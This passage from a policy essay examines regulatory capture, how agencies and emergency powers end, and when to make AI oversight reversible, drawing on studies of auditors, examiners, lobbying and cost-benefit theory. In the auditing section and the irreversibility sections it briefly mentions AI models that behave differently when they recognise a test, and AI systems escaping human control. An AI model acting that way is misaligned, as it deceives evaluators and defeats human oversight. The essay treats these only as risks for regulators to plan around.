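Agarwal and colleagues tested whether state supervisors were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks. Using examiners' career histories from a networking website, they found that state ratings were closer to federal ones where more of the state's examiners had moved on to jobs in finance, perhaps because banks hire good examiners. This counts against the idea that such moves generally make regulators lenient, but a statewide average cannot show how a particular examiner treated a future employer.

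Patent records show which examiner decided each application, so researchers can check whether examiners favor firms that might hire them. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners also granted more patents to other firms that might have hired them, and both effects were strongest in years when firms were recruiting. As a result, the patent office issued lower-quality patents, judged by how often later patents cited them. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but this is one of the few studies to trace how job prospects affect officials' decisions and, through them, something the public cares about.

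Ed deHaan and colleagues reached a nearly opposite result in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They followed the careers of 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, through 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. Overall, the prospect of a private job was associated with tougher enforcement. But some lawyers based in Washington may have gone easy on defendants to please future employers.

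Both results can be right, because an official can impress a future employer either by doing it a favour or by showing skill. An examiner who grants a doubtful patent pleases the firm that applied for it, and few other people notice. An SEC lawyer argues in open court, often against the kind of law firm that might later hire them. Such firms want lawyers who win, and strict enforcement also brings them more clients.

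To see how much visibility matters, suppose a favour adds $20,000 to the value of an official's next job, while a tough decision adds $50,000 if employers notice it. If they notice 80 per cent of tough decisions, each is worth $40,000 on average, and the official gains more by enforcing the rules. At 10 per cent, the average falls to $5,000 and the official gains more by doing favours. The same reasoning could explain why banks hired from states with demanding examiners. However, neither study assigned careers at random, and the lawyers who left the SEC may have been more talented or ambitious than those who stayed.

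This complicates the case for banning industry jobs, which Laffont and Tirole's theory seems to recommend. A ban would remove a reason for patent examiners to do favours, but it might also remove a reason for SEC trial lawyers to win cases. Officials who test unreleased AI models in secret would be more like the examiners, since outsiders could not see whether they had been thorough. Publishing their findings would give them some chance to earn a reputation for finding problems, although nobody could safely publish every detail of a test for dangerous abilities.

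### Early evidence on AI policy

Research on AI policy has nothing comparable to the evidence on rotating bank supervisors. It has mostly catalogued how companies try to gain influence. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials pay attention to. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research and nine mentioned control of information. Seven mentioned the companies' high status, one of the sources of Kwak's cultural capture, and seven mentioned the news media.

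The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. These fears are closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture than to Stigler's picture of an industry that demands barriers against competitors. Fifteen of the 17 experts suspected companies of setting the agenda, but that doesn't show how often companies succeed. Unlike differences between bank ratings, this would be hard to measure even with much better data, because a danger that officials never discussed leaves no record.

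Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a longer list of 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to hype about technology, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common argument accompanying these tactics was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not seek to measure the extent of capture.

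Their results show that such counts depend heavily on which articles are sampled. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection the research group had assembled on the subject, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group but only 3 per cent of the second, and moves between government and industry appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. The low Reuters figures don't show that lobbying is rare, since a news agency seldom reports on routine meetings.

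The categories were also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Carpenter and Moss would not count some of the mechanisms as capture. For example, a company that ignores copyright law may be evading regulators without influencing them.

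Other cases come closer to capture. Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI developer Mistral. To call this capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, one would still have to show that the company's efforts had changed French policy at the public's expense. Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat the capture of AI regulation as an emergency. Their counts can't establish that it is one, but their list is a useful guide to what to look for.

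### Who brings evidence to regulators

Wagner feared that companies could use public comments to bury regulators in technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed duplicates and very short comments, most of which came from individuals, and examined the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

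Companies cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many, and trade associations about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited around eight times as many research articles as companies, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues see little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture, and they note that the companies' comments fit badly with the companies' own calls for evidence-based policy.

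The first conclusion may be too favorable to the companies. Wagner was worried about the volume of material, which a comparison of equally long comments doesn't measure. Companies also submitted 709 comments, more than any other group. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited over three times as many legal sources as companies did, so the two may be dividing the work. The researchers also left out reports attached to the comments, where a company might well put its most technical material. An engineer who describes how a company's own model works doesn't need to cite anything, though officials may have no other way to get that information.

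Civil society groups have interests too. In one part of the analysis, 38 of the 779 commenters produced over half of all citations to a commenter's own work. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were companies. A group can also cite many kinds of source while leaving out those that disagree with it. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" for the variety of sources they cite, but the study did not examine what point each citation supported.

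It also did not measure whether the comments changed anything, since many of the proposals have not led to a rule. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Tran and colleagues describe research by Susan Webb Yackee and others which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that officials did not change the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Officials often cited comments from well-funded groups only to reject them, apparently to build a record that would hold up in court. A company cited throughout the official explanation of a rule may therefore have had most of its arguments rejected.

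### Money spent on lobbying and elections

Lobbying is easier to measure by the money spent than by the arguments made, because US law requires companies to disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta reported more than $24 million for 2024, but the total doesn't show how much went to AI, because Meta also lobbied on subjects such as privacy and competition.

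Election spending can be far larger. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, gave about $250 million to groups that supported Donald Trump in 2024, according to Birhane and colleagues. They add that technology investors and executives pledged tens of millions of dollars in 2025 to promote "industry-friendly policies". Such totals are hard to interpret because donors may have several interests. Musk's car and rocket businesses gave him other reasons to seek political influence, so it would be misleading to count his whole donation as spending on AI policy.

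These sums indicate how much companies think they have at stake. If a campaign costs $10 million and has a one in ten chance of success, it is worth paying for only if the company expects to gain at least $100 million by winning. The sums don't show whether companies got what they wanted. The Trump administration, for example, opposed the AI companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law. Spending may also have effects that don't appear in any vote or rule, such as when a legislator decides not to introduce a bill.

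### Safeguards that have had a real test

Evidence of influence is good where researchers could compare the same auditors or banks under different arrangements. In those settings, what checkers report clearly depends on who pays them and what else they care about. Evidence of harm to the public is more limited. Pollution fell when Gujarat's auditors became more honest, and the patent office granted weaker patents when examiners had future jobs in mind, but strict bank supervision had drawbacks as well as benefits. None of these studies measured a regulator's total benefits and harms to the public, so they don't show whether capture was weak or strong in Carpenter and Moss's sense. For AI, researchers have documented attempts at influence but have not measured how much those attempts changed policy or whom the changes harmed.

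The best-tested safeguard is the Gujarat reform. The old system already had several protections that reformers often recommend. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates for false reports. False reporting was still widespread, because a plant that lost one lenient auditor could hire another.

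Because the reform came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on each other. An auditor who didn't face rechecks could take the higher fee and still accept money from the plant, and a reputation for leniency would still win customers without random assignment. The timing gives some evidence about individual parts. When auditors began to earn more for accuracy in the second year, the pollution they reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Auditors who had recently faced a recheck also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they began to expect rechecks there too.

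The reform was cheap compared with most regulation. It raised the average fee by about 21,000 rupees (some $420) per plant, and the rechecks cost extra. Its main political difficulty is that companies lose the right to choose their auditors. Duflo and colleagues could not name any enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of such auditors, despite repeated calls for one after financial scandals.

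The bank studies also partly test Teachout's proposal to have several enforcers. Before the rotation began, state and federal supervisors both oversaw these banks every year. Agarwal and colleagues compared the banks' ratings before and after the change with those of similar banks whose supervision had stayed the same. Taking turns made supervision more lenient. A second enforcer therefore seems to help most if it can act at any time, because a more lenient one may undo its work while it waits its turn. This comparison is weaker than the one based on the rotation itself, because it relies on finding similar banks.

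Training examiners may also help. States that spent a smaller share of their budget on training had somewhat more lenient supervisors, but states that train their staff well may be better run in other ways. None of these studies tested Kwak's devil's advocates or Bagg's official critics, so no remedy for cultural capture has passed a comparable test.

A government could use most of the Gujarat reform for auditors of AI companies without waiting for further research, since random assignment and a common fund work much the same way in any industry. Rechecking the results would be harder than it is for a chimney, where two engineers can expect similar readings a week apart. Two teams testing the same AI model may disagree about what counts as a dangerous ability, and the model may behave differently if it recognises a test. An auditor could then report a reassuring result and blame the method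 when somebody else found a problem.

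## How long authorities last, and what ends them

If reforms such as Gujarat's fail, the public may prefer to close a regulator and start again. Many political scientists have thought closing one nearly impossible. Theodore Lowi wrote in 1979 that a government body's resources help it survive, and that the longer it survives, the more likely it is to continue. If Lowi was right, legislators should hesitate to create an AI regulator, because they might never be able to close a bad one.

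### Two counts of government bodies

Herbert Kaufman tested this belief in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) and found that 148 of the 175 US government bodies that existed in 1923, or 85 per cent, still existed in 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found nearly the opposite, that 251 of the 426 bodies the US government created between 1946 and 1997 no longer existed by the end of that period. Lewis gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

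The bodies Kaufman studied disappeared at a rate of about 0.3 per cent a year, and those Lewis studied at about 3.9 per cent. At Kaufman's rate, half of all bodies would last for more than 200 years, whereas at Lewis's, half would be gone within 18.

Much of the gap comes from which bodies the two researchers counted. Suppose a government opens ten offices a year, of which five close after five years and five never close. After 50 years it has opened 500 offices and closed 225 of them, or 45 per cent. But 250 of the 275 offices still open are permanent, so a researcher who lists those 275 and checks again 50 years later will find 91 per cent of them open. Kaufman started from a list of this kind, which left out every body that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. He also covered only bodies inside executive departments, which may be less likely to close than independent ones. Lewis's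 sample has the opposite weakness, since it leaves out bodies created before 1946, including those that have lasted longest.

The 59 per cent figure also depends on how Lewis defined an ending. He counted a body as ended if its name, its place in the government and its functions had all changed, even if its staff carried on with some of the same work. In the mid-1990s the government closed the Bureau of Mines and dropped most of its work. It also ended the National Biological Service, but moved most of the staff and work to another science body. Both count as endings. The Interstate Commerce Commission closed in 1995, a century after Olney advised the railroads to make use of it, and Congress gave its remaining functions to a new board. Lewis says that functions usually pass to another body in this way. A count of powers that ended would therefore give a much lower figure, and whether a power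 survives matters more to the companies and citizens subject to it than which body holds it.

Many authorities end because of party politics. In Lewis's estimates, a body's yearly risk of being ended rose by about two-thirds when the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk more than tripled if one party had controlled both the White House and Congress at the start and the other party later controlled both. Bodies that Congress created by statute faced about half the risk of those that presidents created alone. British ministers, too, often close bodies their predecessors set up, especially when the media are paying attention, according to *Ministers Prioritize Scrapping Agencies Over Performance*, a summary of research by Oliver James and colleagues.

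A body's risk of being closed does not always fall as it ages. *Political Learning from Rare Events*, which Lewis wrote with Daniel Carpenter, argues that politicians close a body only after they have learned about it, so a very new body may be safer than one they have watched for some years.

Government bodies do close, but a change of party threatens good regulators as well as bad ones, so closures can't be relied on to remove only the bad ones. Under President Eisenhower, the agriculture secretary abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics. Its forecasts of cotton prices had upset members of Congress, and its survey of a Mississippi community had upset southern conservatives. An AI regulator that published an unwelcome forecast could also be abolished.

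*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) estimates that a typical national constitution since 1789 has lasted about 19 years, although drafters usually want their constitutions to last. The book also reports that constitutions tend to last longer if they are fairly easy to amend, since people who can repair a constitution have less reason to replace it. Entrenching an authority too firmly could therefore shorten its life. However, the estimate measures only formal replacement. A new constitution may keep most of the old one, and a ruler can ignore a constitution that remains in force.

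All these institutions also depended on people, who aged, died and changed their minds. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to weaken those causes of change.

### The end of the Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which Stigler used as an example of a regulator protecting an industry from newcomers, lasted for more than 40 years. It decided which airlines could fly between US states, on which routes and at what fares. Since airlines could not compete much on price, they competed by offering more flights, and their planes often flew half empty.

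The best evidence against the board came from airlines it did not regulate, those that flew only within California or only within Texas. In 1965 Michael Levine, then a law student, pointed out that Californian airlines charged far less to fly between Los Angeles and San Francisco than the board's airlines charged for similar distances elsewhere. Defenders of the board attributed the low fares to California's good weather and unusually heavy traffic. Southwest Airlines then offered similarly low fares in Texas.

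These facts were available for years before Congress acted on them. In 1974 Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired a subcommittee on administrative procedure, was looking for an issue. According to a case study from the Harvard Kennedy School, he consulted the law professor Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, who suggested examining how regulators treated various industries, starting with the board. Breyer organised the hearings around planned themes, including a comparison of fares. A witness from the Ford administration recalls on FindLaw that he and Breyer wrote Kennedy's questions and his own answers the night before. When Kennedy began to quibble with one answer, Breyer poked him in the ribs and told him in a loud whisper that it was the right one.

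The hearings were staged, but they used real fares to show the public a loss that was small for each traveller. Reformers on the left wanted lower prices, those on the right wanted less government, and both could blame the board for inflation. President Ford supported reform, although the same witness recalls that Ford hesitated to let him testify for fear of offending Howard Cannon, the senator who had long led on aviation.

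Most airlines and their unions opposed reform, and small towns worried about losing their flights. Hawaii, more than 2,000 miles from the mainland, depends heavily on airlines, and its senator Daniel Inouye told the airline pilots' association that Congress could improve matters within the existing system (Inouye, 1977, *Floor Remarks on Airline Reform*). By then Cannon had changed sides and was sponsoring a reform bill with Kennedy.

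The board's own chairmen helped to end it. John Robson, whom President Ford appointed, asked Congress in 1976 to reduce the board's control over the industry. President Carter then appointed Alfred Kahn, an economist who wanted competition and later supported abolishing the board. Under Kahn, the board approved deep discounts and opened more routes without waiting for a new law, using the same discretion it had used to keep competitors out. In 1978 fares fell, passengers filled the empty seats and the airlines' profits rose, which badly weakened the prediction that competition would ruin the industry. Several airlines also came to prefer a clear law to guessing what Kahn would allow next.

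Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. The Civil Aeronautics Board lost its control of domestic routes at the end of 1981 and of fares a year later, and it closed at the end of 1984. Most of its surviving powers went to the Department of Transportation and a few to the Postal Service, according to the reference article *Civil Aeronautics Board*. Another body regulated safety throughout.

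The board's history supports Peltzman's view that an industry's hold on its regulator can weaken when politicians have something to gain. It also complicates Laffont and Tirole's case for giving officials less discretion, because tighter rules might have stopped Kahn as well as his predecessors. The reformers could show what competition did to American fares only because Congress had left flights within states outside the board's control, which let them use California and Texas as comparisons. Federal preemption of state AI laws would remove the same kind of comparison.

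### What happens when the time runs out

Congress took years to examine the board seriously. A time limit on a power should make legislators review it without someone like Kennedy pushing them, but it works poorly if the person who benefits from the power can also renew it.

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 makes emergency powers too easy to extend. Declaring an emergency gives the president access to extra powers, such as freezing foreigners' property. The emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, which takes only a short notice. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, after militants took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties kept renewing the emergency for more than four decades.

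The Act also required Congress to consider every six months whether each emergency should end. For decades Congress mostly ignored this duty. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's agreement, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision made such votes invalid. It now has to pass a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. Congress helped end the Covid emergency in 2023, when President Biden agreed to sign its resolution.

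Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 with an expiry date, so the burden was on its supporters to win a new vote each time it was due to expire. The section let US intelligence services collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including messages Americans sent them, without a separate court order for each target.

The 2024 renewal made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026), though supporters and critics still disagreed two years later about what the changes had achieved. Critics mainly wanted to require a warrant before officials could search the collected messages for information about Americans. That proposal failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* reports that an appeals court in 2019 and a trial judge in 2024 gave the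 warrant requirement some support, while the special court that supervises the surveillance rejected it.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008. Congress had extended it twice in April, by ten days and then by six weeks, and the House had passed a three-year renewal that stalled in the Senate. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) counted 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats against it. Some of those Republicans wanted the warrant requirement, and many Democrats were protesting against Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, as temporary head of the intelligence services. The privacy group EPIC, in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), blamed Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reform.

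Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the section lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders already in force last until their own expiry dates. In March, the special court had reportedly approved another year of collection. Before the lapse, the Speaker of the House had warned that about 65 per cent of the president's daily security briefing depended on the section. A month after the lapse, Roll Call found that legislators were in no hurry to renew it. Two senior senators had asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to authorise surveillance that the lapse would otherwise stop. Such an order might let a president keep a power that legislators had declined to renew.

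As of 20 November, Congress had not renewed the section, though collection could continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to do so through the annual defence bill. If the plan succeeds, the section will be renewed before the incoming Democratic majority, which would probably have reformed the programme, can demand changes.

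The expiry date gave critics bargaining power, which they used to win some changes in 2024. But the vote of June 2026 depended heavily on whether Democrats trusted Trump's appointee, and only partly on how the programme had performed. Popper's kind of review requires legislators to compare results with promises, which a deadline cannot make them do. The grace period for existing orders also removed much of the pressure to decide. It may be sensible to let an AI regulator finish its current investigations after its powers expire, but if it can keep working normally for nine months, its opponents and supporters can both put off the debate over renewal.

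### A permanent treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. It allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons for the time being and committed its other members never to get them. In return, the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty required a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

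At the 1995 conference on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, some states without nuclear weapons preferred fixed periods, because future renewal decisions would keep pressure on the five recognized nuclear powers to disarm. The United States and its allies wanted the treaty to be permanent. They argued that a country that expected it to lapse might start preparing to build a bomb. An AI developer might similarly skip safeguards if it expected the rule requiring them to lapse. The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In exchange, members agreed to stronger reviews every five years, a set of disarmament goals, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

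The review conferences continued, but states without nuclear weapons could no longer refuse to renew the treaty if the results disappointed them. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document. It is hard to know whether a fixed term would have produced more disarmament or only more countries with nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states might have ignored a threat not to renew, and any state that made it would have been threatening its own security too. Still, members used their one real deadline to get promises and had little means of enforcing them afterwards.

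The treaty's inspections improved much more than its disarmament record. Iraq was a member, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha, where in practice they checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at Tuwaitha. The old inspections were a serious case of goal displacement, since checking the declared material had become a substitute for checking whether Iraq was building a bomb.

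The IAEA began to use more satellite images and intelligence from governments. In 1997 its board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which a state gives inspectors more information, access to more places and permission to test for traces of undeclared work. Negotiators did not have to amend the treaty, which would have required the consent of all five nuclear states and every other treaty member on the IAEA's board. Separating the basic promise from the methods of checking it made correction possible, as Levinson's distinction between structures and policies would suggest.

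But only a war exposed the failure, and agreeing on the remedy took six more years. The remedy, the Additional Protocol, is also voluntary, so the states that inspectors most need to examine can still refuse the better inspections. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but Iran never ratified the one it signed in 2003 and stopped applying it in 2021.

### Rules and regulators undone in a day

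President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it used an older statute, the Defense Production Act, to require companies to tell the government when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need a vote in Congress or any evidence about how well the order had worked. Lewis's findings suggest that the order was vulnerable because Congress had never enacted it and because a president from the other party took office with his own party in control of Congress.

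The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up after the order, survived. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities. Under Lewis's definition, this would not be an ending because the institute stayed where it was in the government, although its purpose changed more than an agency's purpose does in many mergers.

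A statute gives a regulator more protection, but in the United States it no longer protects most regulators' leaders from dismissal. In 1914 Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law let a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

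On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss those who use it. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 decision that had upheld limits on dismissing FTC commissioners and on which Congress relied when it created many other regulators. In emergency rulings, the court had already let Trump dismiss members of three other independent bodies, including the one for consumer product safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

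The justices left open whether the Federal Reserve is different. In a narrow ruling the same day, they found that the administration had not let a Federal Reserve governor argue her case before Trump fired her (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The Federal Reserve therefore kept its protection for now.

Roberts argued that commissioners answer to the people if the president can remove them, because voters can remove the president. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that some decisions should depend on judgement and expertise as well as on who holds office, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had accepted this arrangement. The two sides disagree about who is entitled to correct a regulator. Under the old law, a president had a harder time dismissing commissioners, but Congress could always rewrite their powers or end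 the commission. The ruling lets presidents remove commissioners more easily, but Congress cannot restore the protection by statute, so the new arrangement is harder to change. Only a later Supreme Court decision or a constitutional amendment could restore the protection.

A president can now also use the threat of dismissal to influence a decision about a single company. An AI regulator on the FTC's model would be vulnerable to this pressure when deciding whether to block a product that the president wanted released. The president could immediately dismiss a commissioner who refused to allow the release, even if the agency's staff tested products well and its statute was likely to last.

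Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but warned that the ruling left presidents in control of enormous powers to make rules and judge cases. Congress had given independent regulators those powers partly because it thought presidents would not control them. Any president who likes having the powers can veto a bill to take them back, so a grant that needed 51 votes in the Senate could need 67 to undo. Gorsuch calls this a "ratchet effect". The FTC still has its powers under more than 80 statutes, but it had only two commissioners left when the court ruled.

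## Which mistake is harder to undo

Gorsuch worried about powers that are easy to hand over and hard to take back. Supporters of a strong AI authority have a similar worry about AI itself, since nobody could recall a system that had escaped human control. The five views of oversight disagree most on this point, because both a failure to restrain AI and the restraint itself may be irreversible.

### The value of a choice that can still change

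In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and Claude Henry (*Investment decisions under uncertainty*) showed that people make irreversible decisions too often when they weigh costs against benefits in the usual way, which replaces each uncertain quantity with its average. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

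Suppose a forest would be worth 200 as farmland. Left standing, it is worth 300 if it contains valuable species and 40 if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely. Its average value standing is 170, so a planner who has to choose today clears it. Now suppose a survey will settle the question next year, and a farm that starts a year late is worth 180. A planner who waits will keep the forest if the survey finds the species and clear it if not, which is worth (300 + 180) ÷ 2 = 240 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 40 more than clearing it today. Economists call this gain option value, or quasi-option value, and it exists even for planners who don't mind taking risks.

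The gain depends on the survey. Without it, the planner would know no more next year than today, and waiting would only reduce the farm's value from 200 to 180. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, stresses that delay gains nothing if it cannot help people learn more.

Both sides of the argument about AI can use this reasoning, because each fears a step that, like clearing the forest, can't be undone. People who fear AI can argue that developers should not release a superintelligent system until somebody knows how to control it. Those who fear an AI authority can argue that legislators should wait until they know whether they need one before creating one that nobody can remove.

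Doing nothing can also be irreversible. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (1986), Fisher and Hanemann considered a lake that slowly fills with pollution. Other fish may replace the trout, which then may not return even if the water becomes clean again. Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if, once it passes without action, no later discovery could make action worthwhile. During such a period, the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for acting now, because people who do nothing will be unable to use what they learn. If the damage becomes irreversible only after a delay, the prospect of learning may favour either acting now or waiting.

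Supporters of a strong authority think the critical period for AI is near or has already begun. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will see problems in time to respond. The two sides could agree on all the economics and still disagree about whether a useful warning will come before the point of no return.

### When the damage and the remedy are both permanent

Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) puts both kinds of irreversibility into one calculation. In its invented example, a policy to end a form of pollution costs $2 billion and prevents damage worth $2.5 billion on average, so an ordinary comparison favors adopting it now. But in ten years people will learn whether each ton does half as much harm as they expected or one and a half times as much. If the $2 billion can't be recovered, waiting is better by $87 million, because the money won't be spent if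 the harm turns out to be small.

Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. If the pollution clears at 1 per cent a year instead of 2, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million. If the pollution still clears at 2 per cent but people can recover 90 per cent of the policy's cost by cancelling it, acting now is better by $98 million.

Pindyck also widened the range of possible harm while keeping the average the same. When none of the policy's cost could be recovered, the wider range raised the advantage of waiting from $87 million to $506 million. When 90 per cent of the cost could be recovered, it made no difference, and acting now was still better. If AI is similar, "we don't know enough yet" is a better argument against creating a permanent authority than against creating one that legislators can close. People who want early action therefore have their own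 reason to make the authority reversible.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because the pollution Pindyck describes builds up gradually, and people are still there to learn about it after ten years. A reversible authority may also be less effective, since developers have less reason to pay for safeguards if they expect the rule to lapse.

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. If a halt delays a cure by ten years, ending the halt will not bring back the patients who died. Bostrom (2026), whose urn of inventions is a leading argument for strong global authority, takes such losses seriously in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and his models suggest that even a high chance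 of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But the models consider only people who are already alive, all of whom will eventually die without some great advance in medicine. Someone who also cares about future generations has much more to lose from extinction and less to lose from delay.

### Too early to know, too late to control

Option value explains why people might wait for evidence, but evidence often arrives after control has become difficult. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can control a technology early on, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Few people in 1900 could have foreseen suburbs where nobody can get to work without a car, and banning cars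 from such a suburb now would strand its residents.

Supporters of a strong authority conclude that governments should restrain AI before hospitals, armies and whole economies depend on it. But an authority can also become hard to change before people know its effects. In its first years, nobody knows whether it will be captured or become rigid. By the time people find out, companies have planned around its rules and officials have built careers in it.

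Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. He listed signs that a mistaken decision would be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy investment and dependence on special infrastructure. He applied these to nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. The data centres that train frontier models show all four signs, and so would a worldwide authority that kept most AI chips in a few guarded buildings. Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge did not say who counts as affected by a technology, or how they could gain any influence over it. The same objection applies to an oversight authority, because making it easy to correct does not determine who may correct it.

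### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Fisher and Hanemann note that the case for controlling a danger is weaker if people learn mainly by leaving it uncontrolled, and stronger if they learn mainly by controlling it. Developers often say they have to build powerful models to learn how to make them safe. Someone could equally say that governments have to create an AI regulator to learn how to run one well.

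In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns about a technology both by scaling it up, which it cannot reverse, and by waiting. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, and may know more than the regulator. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives. Scaling up slowly preserves the option to stop later. The regulator would also have no reason to abandon this rule later, so the rule avoids Kydland and Prescott's time-inconsistency problem. But the regulator in the model wants what society wants, so the proof supports gradual limits on AI without addressing a regulator that misuses them.

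Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. This outcome is weak evidence about how big a risk people took. If building those systems had carried a 5 per cent chance of disaster, there would still have been a 95 per cent chance of learning all this safely.

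Waiting helps only if people use the time well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works through a scenario based on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. At full speed, development takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of AI. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk without delaying development by more than 12 months, so that a rival does not catch up. To meet the cap, safety research has to halve the risk about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all of the company's computing power, so the research takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, it would take about 34 months, and no rule could satisfy both the cap and the limit on delay.

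If safety research is productive enough, a company that does it before resuming development could lower the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent. But as Gan emphasises, nobody has measured how productive this research is, so a temporary halt could be worth a great deal or almost nothing. Legislators would have to decide on a halt before they knew which.

### Three designs compared

Suppose, as an invented example, that a catastrophe and permanent misrule would each do 1,000 units of harm. With no authority, the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent. A permanent authority cuts it to 1 per cent but has a 5 per cent chance of turning into misrule. An authority with a sunset clause cuts the chance of catastrophe only to 2 per cent, perhaps because some developers wait for it to expire. It is just as likely to turn into misrule, but review ends the misrule half the time.

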